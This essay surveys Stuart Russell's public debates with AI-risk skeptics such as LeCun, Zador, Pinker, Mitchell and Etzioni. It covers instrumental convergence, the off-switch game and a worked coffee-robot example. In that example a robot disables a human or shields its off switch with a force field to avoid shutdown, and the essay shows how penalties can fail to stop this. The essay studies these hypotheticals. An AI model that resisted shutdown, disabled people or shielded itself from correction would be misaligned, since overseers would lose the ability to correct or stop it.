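# Stuart Russell's public debates with skeptics of AI risk

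## Russell's argument and the first skeptics he answered

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Since 2014 he has argued publicly that AI could escape human control if researchers keep building it in the usual way. Several prominent colleagues have called this worry confused, premature or bad for the field, and Russell has answered many of them by name. The debates concern superintelligence (AI that makes better decisions than people across nearly all real-world tasks) and the existential risk it might pose (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects).

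The textbook matters because it makes Russell a critic from within the field. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers. The first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He took that view publicly in an April 2014 article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He now wants to replace the framework his own students learned, and the fourth edition of the textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, says there is good reason to think that framework inadequate.

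### The standard model and its flaw

Russell calls that framework the "standard model", a phrase he said in testimony to the US Senate that he had borrowed from physics (Russell, 2023). People supply a fixed objective, often written as a number to maximise, and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. For example, a company tells its navigation app to minimise travel time, and the app searches the routes. Many other fields use the same approach. Control engineers minimise a cost function, and statisticians minimise a loss function. In a podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell traced the habit back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Russell said that people in technical fields have since taken the objective as given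 and said little about where a good one comes from.

The problem of value alignment is how to make what a machine pursues match what people want. A taxi driver asked to get to the airport as fast as possible knows, without being told, that the passenger does not want to travel at 200 kilometres an hour. A machine with a fixed objective has only that objective to guide it. Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for and starved. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell allowed that people could in theory specify everything they care about in advance, but thought it extremely unlikely in practice.

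In 2014, Russell gave a short mathematical argument for why it is so dangerous to leave something out of a machine's objective. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces it. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a warehouse has 10 units of effort to divide between speed *s* and safety *r*, so that *s* + *r* = 10. A machine told to maximise *s* chooses *s* = 10 and *r* = 0. If the product *s* × *r* comes closer to what people want, the best split is 5 and 5, which scores 25, while the machine's plan scores zero. This doesn't always happen. If safety required no effort, the machine would have no reason to change it. The danger comes from variables that compete with the objective for the same resources, and a more capable machine can affect more of them.

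The other half of the argument concerns instrumental goals, things pursued only because they help to achieve something else. Someone who wants to attend a wedding abroad renews a passport without caring about passports. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, a claim called instrumental convergence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, explained the reasoning in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). More resources and greater ability help with nearly any goal. An agent is also more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. Even a machine whose only goal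 is to compute more digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and to keep anyone from interfering with them.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that aim to serve what people want without being certain what that is. A new assistant who has to book a hotel and finds only rooms at $900 a night asks before paying. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a machine unsure of its objective will likewise ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. He and his colleagues put this claim into mathematical form as the off-switch game. The approach changes the usual mathematical model of a choice problem, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards, and normally treats the rewards as known. When the rewards are unknown, a person's choices, including saying "Don't do that," become evidence about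 them, and the problem becomes a two-player game between the person and the machine.

### Four questions that run together

Russell's critics often disagree with him about different questions: whether a machine will come to protect itself when nobody has programmed it to, whether competent designers will give powerful machines wrong objectives, whether anyone could correct such a mistake in time, and whether any of this deserves attention now. An answer to one question doesn't settle the others. An engineer might grant that self-preservation follows from almost any objective and still expect testing to catch it. Another might think the danger is real but that it is too early to work on it.

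Russell doubts that mistakes can be corrected in time when they affect many people at once. A surgeon with a bad idea about how to operate, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, finds out after three or four patients. A drug company may sell billions of pills before the heart attacks show up, which is why the United States has a Food and Drug Administration. Software can reach as many people as a drug but has no such regulator. His usual example is the algorithm that chooses what social-media users see so as to maximise click-through, the chance that they click. The algorithm can learn people's tastes, but Russell argues that it can score higher by changing people so that they become easier to predict, as people with extreme views are. It is less clear how much harm has followed, and Russell's own wording varies. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, while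 *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization. The second wording is easier to defend, because the argument identifies an incentive to manipulate users but doesn't measure how much manipulation has occurred.

### The Edge discussion of 2014

*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) began an early public exchange in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, was responding to warnings from Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. He thought that talk of AI as a coming creature was a kind of religion, and that it hid real people, such as the translators who are not paid when their work feeds translation software. To address the danger itself, he imagined cheap, printable drones that kill. He argued that it hardly matters whether teenagers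 or an algorithm send them out, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that this is the part to control.

MIRI answered that Lanier's argument was like crediting human dominance of the planet to our actuators instead of our intelligence. This reply seems right, though limited. Lanier's experiment holds the drones fixed and changes only who directs them, so it cannot show what a cleverer director would do to acquire other means. His essay also discusses recommendation engines, Russell's favourite example. Lanier wrote that nobody has a baseline of people whom the engines have not already influenced, so nobody can tell where measuring taste ends and manipulating it begins. That supports Russell's worry but also makes it harder to prove.

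Pinker and Russell both sent comments. Pinker objected that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate. Setting aside consciousness and malice, Russell argued that the objective people specify may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources in order to complete its task.

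The two comments conflict less than they appear to. Both men hold that intelligence does not give a system its goals, and Russell's argument does not depend on AI lusting for power. If anything, Pinker's premise supports Russell's argument, because it implies that intelligence alone would not give a system good goals. Pinker's remarks on psychology do not refute the claim that a system can seek to preserve itself as a means to some other goal.

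### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 the argument turned to what experts believed. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, had the field's scholarly association, the AAAI, send an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long records of significant work. Its only question was when we will achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 Fellows, or 41 percent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni's article in *MIT Technology Review* carried a headline to the effect that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

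Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he objected to being counted among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that the survey had not asked about threats. Etzioni had inferred safety from the predicted dates by treating 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell noted that Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. The two groups did not disagree much on dates. In the median answers that MIRI reports for top-cited researchers, human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's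 figures would equally have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't establish what will happen then or when to start preparing. Let *T* be the years until superintelligence and *L* the years needed to learn how to control it. Work has to begin within *T* − *L* years. If *T* is 40, work can wait 30 years if *L* is 10, but it has to start now if *L* is also 40. Etzioni's poll addressed only *T*, and nobody knew *L*. Russell's argument did not require superintelligence to be close, and he did not think it was. He wrote in *Scientific American* that there were probably decades in which to plan. The better argument for waiting is that early work may be wasted on machines very different from the ones that eventually arrive, which the poll did not cover.

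Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, welcomed the agreement that claims about risk need data, and said that time would tell on the remaining differences. He did not address the complaint about the missing question. Both polls are at least ten years old, and neither is a good guide to what researchers think today.

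### The objections in *Human Compatible*

By 2019 Russell had a collection of skeptics' arguments. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article that *IEEE Spectrum* adapted from his book, he dismisses some in a line each, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He answers others at greater length.

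Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also objected to the Mars comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. The asteroid analogy slightly favors Russell, since the asteroid's arrival date and physics are known, but it is enough to answer Ng's suggestion that the problem can wait simply because it is distant.

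Some skeptics went further and doubted that superintelligence was possible. A report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found this odd coming from AI researchers and answered with a story he often tells. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine"; the next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell uses the story to argue against staking the future on AI research failing. One anecdote cannot show that it will succeed, and Russell says in *Human Compatible* that success is not certain.

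Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected on more philosophical grounds that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but this has not protected chimpanzees from humans.

Another charge was that worrying about AI means opposing its benefits. Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions ignore the medical errors and car accidents AI could prevent, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He also thinks the benefits are a reason to work on the risk, because they will not arrive unless the risk is controlled. If AI had no benefits, nobody would build it and there would be no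 risk to discuss. He cites nuclear power, where the capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. This answers the accusation, but a trade-off remains. If caution delays a safer car by five years, people die in accidents it would have prevented, and a critic could read the history of nuclear power as a warning about the harm alarm can do. Russell would need to show that the danger is large enough to justify the delay.

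Russell reports that AI researchers most often reply that we can always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent machine will anticipate this and act to prevent it, because it cannot achieve its objective when it is off. He compares trying to switch it off to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. AlphaGo itself has never resisted anybody because it deals only with the board, and Russell's argument requires a machine that can reason about more than that. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that such programs pose no threat because they rely on assumptions that fail in the real world, such as being able to see the whole situation, but that researchers are removing those assumptions one at a time. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical chess machine that can reason beyond the board. It might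 blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power, and neither would be a malfunction if winning is its only objective.

Rodney Brooks, a noted roboticist, raised a different objection. He argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell agrees that the program might understand this. But the trouble matters to people because it affects something they value, and a machine whose objective leaves that thing out has no reason to treat it as trouble. Russell relies here on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to drive to certain addresses. This reply holds for a machine with a fixed objective, which is the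 kind Russell was discussing. However, a designer could still use the machine's understanding of people to specify its objective, which is close to what Russell himself proposes.

### Mitchell's criticism

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, denied that goals and intelligence can be separated in this way. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, first published in the *New York Times* that October, took up Russell's example of a climate-control machine that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of the people. She found the machine incoherent because it is supposed to surpass us in general wisdom and social skill, yet it lacks ordinary common sense. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate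 from the rest, and that a generally intelligent machine would be the same. In her view, its objectives would develop as it lived among people rather than being "inserted", and common sense and social judgment would temper how it pursued them.

She borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons do rapid calculations, but the person cannot use them to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to its own fast circuits, in which case the familiar idea of a human mind with a computer's speed and precision would be a fantasy.

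Part of Mitchell's argument has the same problem as Brooks's objection. If common sense means knowing what people meant, Russell's climate machine may have plenty of it. Mitchell needs the stronger claim that a machine cannot be generally intelligent without also caring, at least somewhat, about what people care about. She says she believes something like this but cannot prove it. Her view has some support, since the only general intelligence anyone had studied when she wrote was human, and humans do combine intelligence with such concern. But people with ample common sense have pursued appalling ends. Russell also described corporations, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, as machines that use people as components and optimise quarterly profit, to the detriment of the climate. If he is right, a system can lack social judgment even when all its parts have it.

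Mitchell and Russell are closer on how a machine might come to have decent goals. Mitchell expects it to absorb them from human society, and Russell told Fridman that machines could learn what is reasonable to pursue in much the same way children do, from those around them. But Mitchell expects this learning to come with general intelligence, while Russell thinks engineers will have to build it in from the start, because a machine with a fixed objective would have no reason to change that objective.

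## The 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun, Zador and Bengio

In the same autumn as Mitchell's article, Russell argued on Facebook with Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, about whether a machine would protect itself without being programmed to. LeCun had earlier told the BBC that *Terminator* scenarios would not happen, because engineers would not give robots human drives such as hunger, power or self-preservation. In a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". A robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", he said, so any goal gives it a reason to stay in existence. He added that people had explained this to LeCun in very simple terms. LeCun took this to mean that Russell was calling him stupid, and pasted the passage into the 2019 thread, which Ben Pace preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador,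 and More* (2019).

The thread began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that *Scientific American* published on September 26, 2019. They argued, much as Pinker had on Edge, that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. Orangutans are clever and live largely solitary lives, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. The males of both species fight over access to females, so Zador and LeCun linked dominance to testosterone more than to intelligence. They expected AI to cause harm through weapons, lost jobs and inequality, and thought the takeover story distracted from those harms.

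The animal examples show that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to rule others. They are less informative about a machine that could complete its task more reliably if nobody could interfere.

### The coffee robot

Elliot Olds, one of the first people to comment, wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from making money. He said he had never seen LeCun address this argument directly.

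Russell then put the argument in mathematical form, using a Markov decision process in which the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that this required no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and called it "a simple mathematical observation".

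Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.01 before the coffee arrives. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, while disabling the human is worth 1. The robot therefore disables the human to gain 0.01. It would do so even if the probability were one in a million, because the model includes no other reward or penalty.

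Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the Université de Montréal who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to respond to this. LeCun gave five numbered replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, meaning additions to the objective that penalise particular harms.
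3. Only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appears.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus has almost no intelligence and can still kill a person.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

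In his first reply, LeCun concedes more than he seems to have intended. If self-preservation disappears when the coffee arrives, the robot had it until then, which is what Russell had said in *Vanity Fair*. The reply also applies only to tasks that end, and making money in the stock market does not. In his third reply, LeCun overlooks MIRI's point that a machine has reason to protect its goal, since the robot would fail to get the coffee if someone rewrote its objective, just as it would if someone switched it off. His last two replies are about defeating a machine that has already gone wrong. He gave no evidence that the defending machine would win every time, and somebody would have to give it a sound objective too.

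LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. His main argument was that it would be relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build a superintelligent machine but stupid enough to give it an idiotic objective.

Zador questioned a different step, the assumption that disabling the human would be the best plan. He thought killing is almost never optimal. A robot that is not omnipotent, he argued, risks retaliation if it kills people, and may also face "protector robots" that others have built solely to stop such killings. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

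Russell answered that this was like saying 2 + 2 is not 4, because if one of the 2s were a 3 the sum would be different. His claim is true in the model as he defined it, but LeCun and Zador were changing the model. Their changes do work on the numbers above. If the designers subtract a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the human, that plan is worth 0.95, so the robot does better to leave the human alone and collect 0.99. A 5 percent chance that someone retaliates and stops the robot has the same effect. Any penalty or risk above 0.01 reverses the choice.

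However, a penalty of 0.01 is enough only because the coffee is worth so little and the human so rarely interferes. In general, the penalty has to exceed the value of the task multiplied by the chance of being switched off. For a task worth 1,000 on the same scale, with a 20 percent chance of interference, it has to exceed 200. Zador's force field is a third option and harder to prevent. It keeps the robot running without hurting anyone, so it is worth the full 1, and a penalty for disabling people does not discourage it. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is another outcome he wants to avoid. The designers could penalise force fields too, but they would first have to anticipate them, and then whatever the robot might try next. The example therefore leaves open whether designers will penalise every harm that a capable machine might find useful.

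Zador replied that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, and he thought the killer robot was that sort of solution, valid but unnatural. He wrote that people fix on it because killing is what people tend to resort to. That is a fair criticism of how often stories about AI end in murder. But a machine that maximises a score won't favour natural solutions unless someone designs the score to reward them.

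LeCun compared Russell's scenario to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which he said was true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would seek dominance too. In the coffee example, the robot's drive to stay on is indeed weak, since it would give up at most 0.01 of a coffee to guarantee that it does. But the drive gets stronger as the task becomes more valuable or interference more likely, so there is no reason to expect it to stay weak in general.

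### Why anyone would build it

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, put LeCun's question more gently. She accepted that value alignment was difficult and still a research problem, but asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

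Russell said that people build misaligned machines "all the time". His examples included the algorithms that maximise clicks on social media and Google's photo-labelling software, which had labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as gorillas. Nobody at Google wanted that result, but the designers had minimised the total number of errors, an objective that treats all mistakes as equally bad. Russell concluded that there was no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing them, and that researchers had to change how they do AI. Rossi was more optimistic and thought that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning could bring the problem closer to a solution.

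Bengio then summarised the debate. He thought it came down to whether people can handle misaligned values, which was not certain, though he found it reasonable to think they eventually would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and Russell was not. Neither LeCun nor Zador had given a figure. If that figure were right, Russell's side would still have a case, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone comes to nearly eight million expected deaths. Bengio also had a worry that didn't depend on superintelligence, which was that a single person greedy for power might release a dangerous machine even if safe designs exist.

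LeCun replied that humanity had been correcting misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws add penalties to what adults already care about, so that "don't steal" becomes an instrumental goal for anyone who wants to stay out of prison. Governments do the same to corporations, which he called superhuman and superintelligent entities. He argued that machines should be much easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly, whereas laws and schooling can only work on people from outside. He proposed giving machines a trainable part of the objective, so that the people in charge could teach them to behave without reprogramming.

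Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines than over one another, and hoped that learned values would prove more robust than hard rules. But he could not rule out that future systems might be clever enough to defeat attempts to give them harmless objectives. LeCun suggested building equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, evaluates whether they look real. Bengio, who knew these networks well, doubted the comparison. He wrote that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output that happens to score well. His example is relevant to the whole dispute because it shows a system exploiting the discriminator's errors in ordinary machine learning, without any superintelligence.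 He said he liked Russell's idea of making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids actions that might hurt them.

LeCun thought all this premature. He wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine with real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line and also quoted Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who likened the worry to people in the fourteenth century fretting about traffic accidents when they needed better hygiene. Russell answered that he did not need to know how a future machine would work, because his argument applied to any system that optimises a fixed objective and became more serious as such systems improved. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained the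 systems in advance, and the systems then carried out the task without referring to the objective, so they could not devise new strategies for it. That was a good reason not to fear the systems of 2019 but a weaker reason to put off research. It has also dated, because the abstract of Bengio's later talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* describes the ability of AI systems to act on their own as rising exponentially.

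### The clickthrough exchange

LeCun cited Facebook as a case in which people had been able to correct an objective. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared.

Russell replied that this supported his argument. Facebook had stopped, he wrote, because "it was the wrong objective function." LeCun had said that only extremely stupid people would put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. Russell wrote that Facebook had given its platform the wrong objective, and that the platform, though not super-smart, was super-powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day. He was glad the company had been able to reset the objective, but assumed the platform was still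 optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation that was itself maximising profit.

Russell told this story differently in his 2020 conversation with Pinker, which the Future of Life Institute published. In that version, he asks LeCun why Facebook stopped using click-through, and LeCun answers that it was the incorrect objective. LeCun does not say this in Pace's archive. He says that Facebook changed the objective, and Russell says that the old one was wrong. An admission by Facebook's chief AI scientist would be evidence of the company's reasons, whereas Russell's answer was an inference. The inference was reasonable, since LeCun wrote later in the thread that the Facebook story was unremarkable and that people take measures when bad side effects emerge.

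The episode supports both Russell and LeCun, but on different questions. As Russell predicted, capable engineers deployed a flawed objective to an enormous number of people. They also noticed the flaw and replaced the objective, which LeCun had said they would do, and the software did nothing to stop them. Neither man estimated how much damage the objective did in the meantime.

Russell also compared the problem to what economists call externalities, the damage a system does to things its objective leaves out. A government can measure and tax pollution, but it is much harder to put a price on changing what people want or believe. He therefore suggested that machines should leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

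### Whether existential threats need a designer

LeCun accepted that there would be mistakes, as there had been with early jetliners that lost their wings. But he did not think anyone would build an existential threat by accident. He wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

Russell answered with the example of climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat, though nobody designed it to be one. People created corporations to maximise profit, and the fossil-fuel companies became very powerful. He wrote that these companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race", winning in practice even though they lost the academic argument. Russell credited the computer scientist Danny Hillis with the idea of seeing such a company as a machine with a badly chosen objective.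 When Russell repeated the example to Pinker in 2020, Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

Pinker's explanation may well be the better history, but LeCun's claim still fails, because Pinker also attributes the damage to people pursuing something else. LeCun had undercut the claim himself a little earlier in the thread, when he wrote that society occasionally fails to align corporations and governments, and that this was a more immediate existential threat than AI. Presumably he did not mean that anyone designed those failures. The analogy is a weaker guide to how a machine would behave, because corporations consist of people, who can lobby, vote and be sued, and the difficulty in regulating them has been mostly political. But it does show that people may fail to change an objective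 even when they know it is harmful.

LeCun ended by listing points he thought they might agree on. He said that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects emerge. He added that there should be an easy way to train the finer points through interaction, much as adults educate children. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that "somehow" nobody could modify.

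The coffee robot is an example of how that could happen, if the machine were capable enough to block the change. In the last substantial comment in the archive, Bengio gave a second reason for concern. He wrote that as agents become more powerful, they can more easily exploit a flawed objective and the flaw does more damage, so people have less time to react.

### Where LeCun and Bengio went next

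Three years later, LeCun published a design for the kind of autonomous machine he had said nobody knew how to build. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that predicts the consequences of its actions and plans accordingly. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the machine's objectives would come from a cost module, which computes a single number for the machine's "discomfort". The machine acts to keep this number low over the long run. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is "hard-wired and immutable" and registers immediate discomfort, including any breach of built-in rules of behaviour. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

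In the 2019 thread, LeCun wanted part of the objective to be trainable so that people could teach the machine to behave. In his 2022 design, the trainable part only predicts the intrinsic cost, which training cannot change. This would prevent a machine from learning to bypass its guardrails, but it makes getting them right at the start more important. The design also counts damage to the machine as discomfort, which gives it a mild drive for self-preservation, although LeCun had said that robots would have none. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could lead to controllable and kind machines only if someone solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

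Bengio told Marina Mogilko, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that he realised in 2023 that AI was on a course that could be very dangerous for humanity and democracy, and changed the direction of his work. That year he and Russell both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. In June 2023 Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat, and The Hub interviewed them both for the event. In October they were arguing on Facebook again, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. By then Bengio, who had mediated in the 2019 debate, had adopted one of its arguments. He wrote in *AI Scientists* that the goals people give an AI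 system could indirectly yield a goal of self-preservation.

Bengio set out to build a machine with no goals, whereas Russell wants one that is unsure of its goals. Fortune (2026) describes Bengio's "Scientist AI" as a system meant to understand the world and answer truthfully, without trying to please or persuade anyone. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared it to a simulator of the laws of physics, which have no preference about how things turn out.

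LeCun, who had by then left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, rejected the premise in early 2026 after Bengio presented it at a summit in Delhi. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his response. LeCun did not believe that a system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but argued that this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wrote that AI systems should have goals, and that engineers should build them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within safety guardrails.

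If LeCun's design worked as described, the machine would always obey its objective and guardrails. The coffee robot would also obey if it were penalized for disabling people but not for using force fields. Guaranteed obedience therefore makes it more important that the guardrails are complete, and LeCun does not explain in his post how designers would know that they were.

Russell's objection to Bengio is partly about the word "objective". Engineers train a predictor with the objective of predicting accurately, but this need not give it a goal about what happens in the world. In an April 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio told Wiblin that he could have explained this better and had concentrated too much on predictors that do not act. He agreed that his approach was more compatible with AI agents than people had realised. He now described it as a way of building honesty into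 AI by changing, among other things, the training objective.

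## The dispute with Steven Pinker

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, a defence of reason, science and progress, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker returned to the doubts he had raised on Edge. In a chapter on existential threats, he dismissed the danger from AI, citing a survey of researchers and a list of experts who he said shared his doubts, including Stuart Russell.

### Pinker's list of experts

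Phil Torres (now Émile Torres), a writer on existential risk, objected in *Salon* that Russell does worry about badly designed AI. Pinker defended himself in January 2019, in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He pointed out that Russell had also written, in the same article that described the danger, that there were "reasons for optimism" and had listed five ways people would manage the risks. Pinker saw these as reasons to think the fear was misconceived in the first place.

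That does not justify the listing, because a person can expect engineers to solve a problem and still think it serious, and Russell had been saying for years that this one was. In 2016 he had publicly objected when Oren Etzioni counted him among those who were not worried. Torres also complained that Pinker quoted people who disagreed with him. Pinker replied that he had used their words as apt sayings, without attributing a position to anyone. This is a fair defence of borrowing a phrase, but listing people as skeptical experts does attribute a position to them. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a comment on *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now*, found Torres's longer essay uncharitable but valued its tracing of quotations to their sources. Russell did not mention the list when he and Pinker talked in 2020.

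Pinker also made a better argument in his letter. He accused Russell of a "two-step", describing an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. Nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, he wrote, and even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. Asking for a safeguard that a design lacks is ordinary safety engineering, so the accusation holds only if the safeguards are obvious. The guard on a food processor deals with a hazard anyone can see, but Russell thinks the people who write a powerful machine's objective will fail to see most of the hazards.

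### Whether superintelligence means anything

In June 2020 Russell and Pinker talked for nearly two hours on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. When they discussed existential risk, Pinker questioned the idea of superintelligence. He said that in many discussions one could replace the word with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. In his view, people imagine an AI that cures cancer or ends war in the Middle East without saying what its intelligence would consist of. He did not think anyone could compare a squirrel or an octopus with a human and then picture even more of the same thing.

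Russell agreed that there is no single scale of intelligence, but said his argument did not need one. He compared real life with Go, an easier problem in which machines already make better decisions than people. A Go player can see the whole board, knows all the rules, and picks from a couple of hundred legal moves over a couple of hundred turns. A person has to infer or learn much of what matters, and has about 600 muscles to move perhaps ten times a second. That comes to 6,000 choices a second, or more than a trillion over a six-year doctorate. People cope by planning in larger units, such as taking a course or reading a book.

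Researchers can relax these restrictions one at a time. Russell said that if the machine still made better decisions than people after the last one was relaxed, it would outperform people in the real world. This gives "superintelligence" a meaning that doesn't depend on ranking octopuses, so it answers Pinker's complaint about the concept. It does not show that researchers can take every step, and Russell himself called the result conceivable but did not call it plausible.

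### Dominance and self-preservation

Pinker repeated his argument from Edge that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell called this a straw man and said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed that a will to dominate was the problem.

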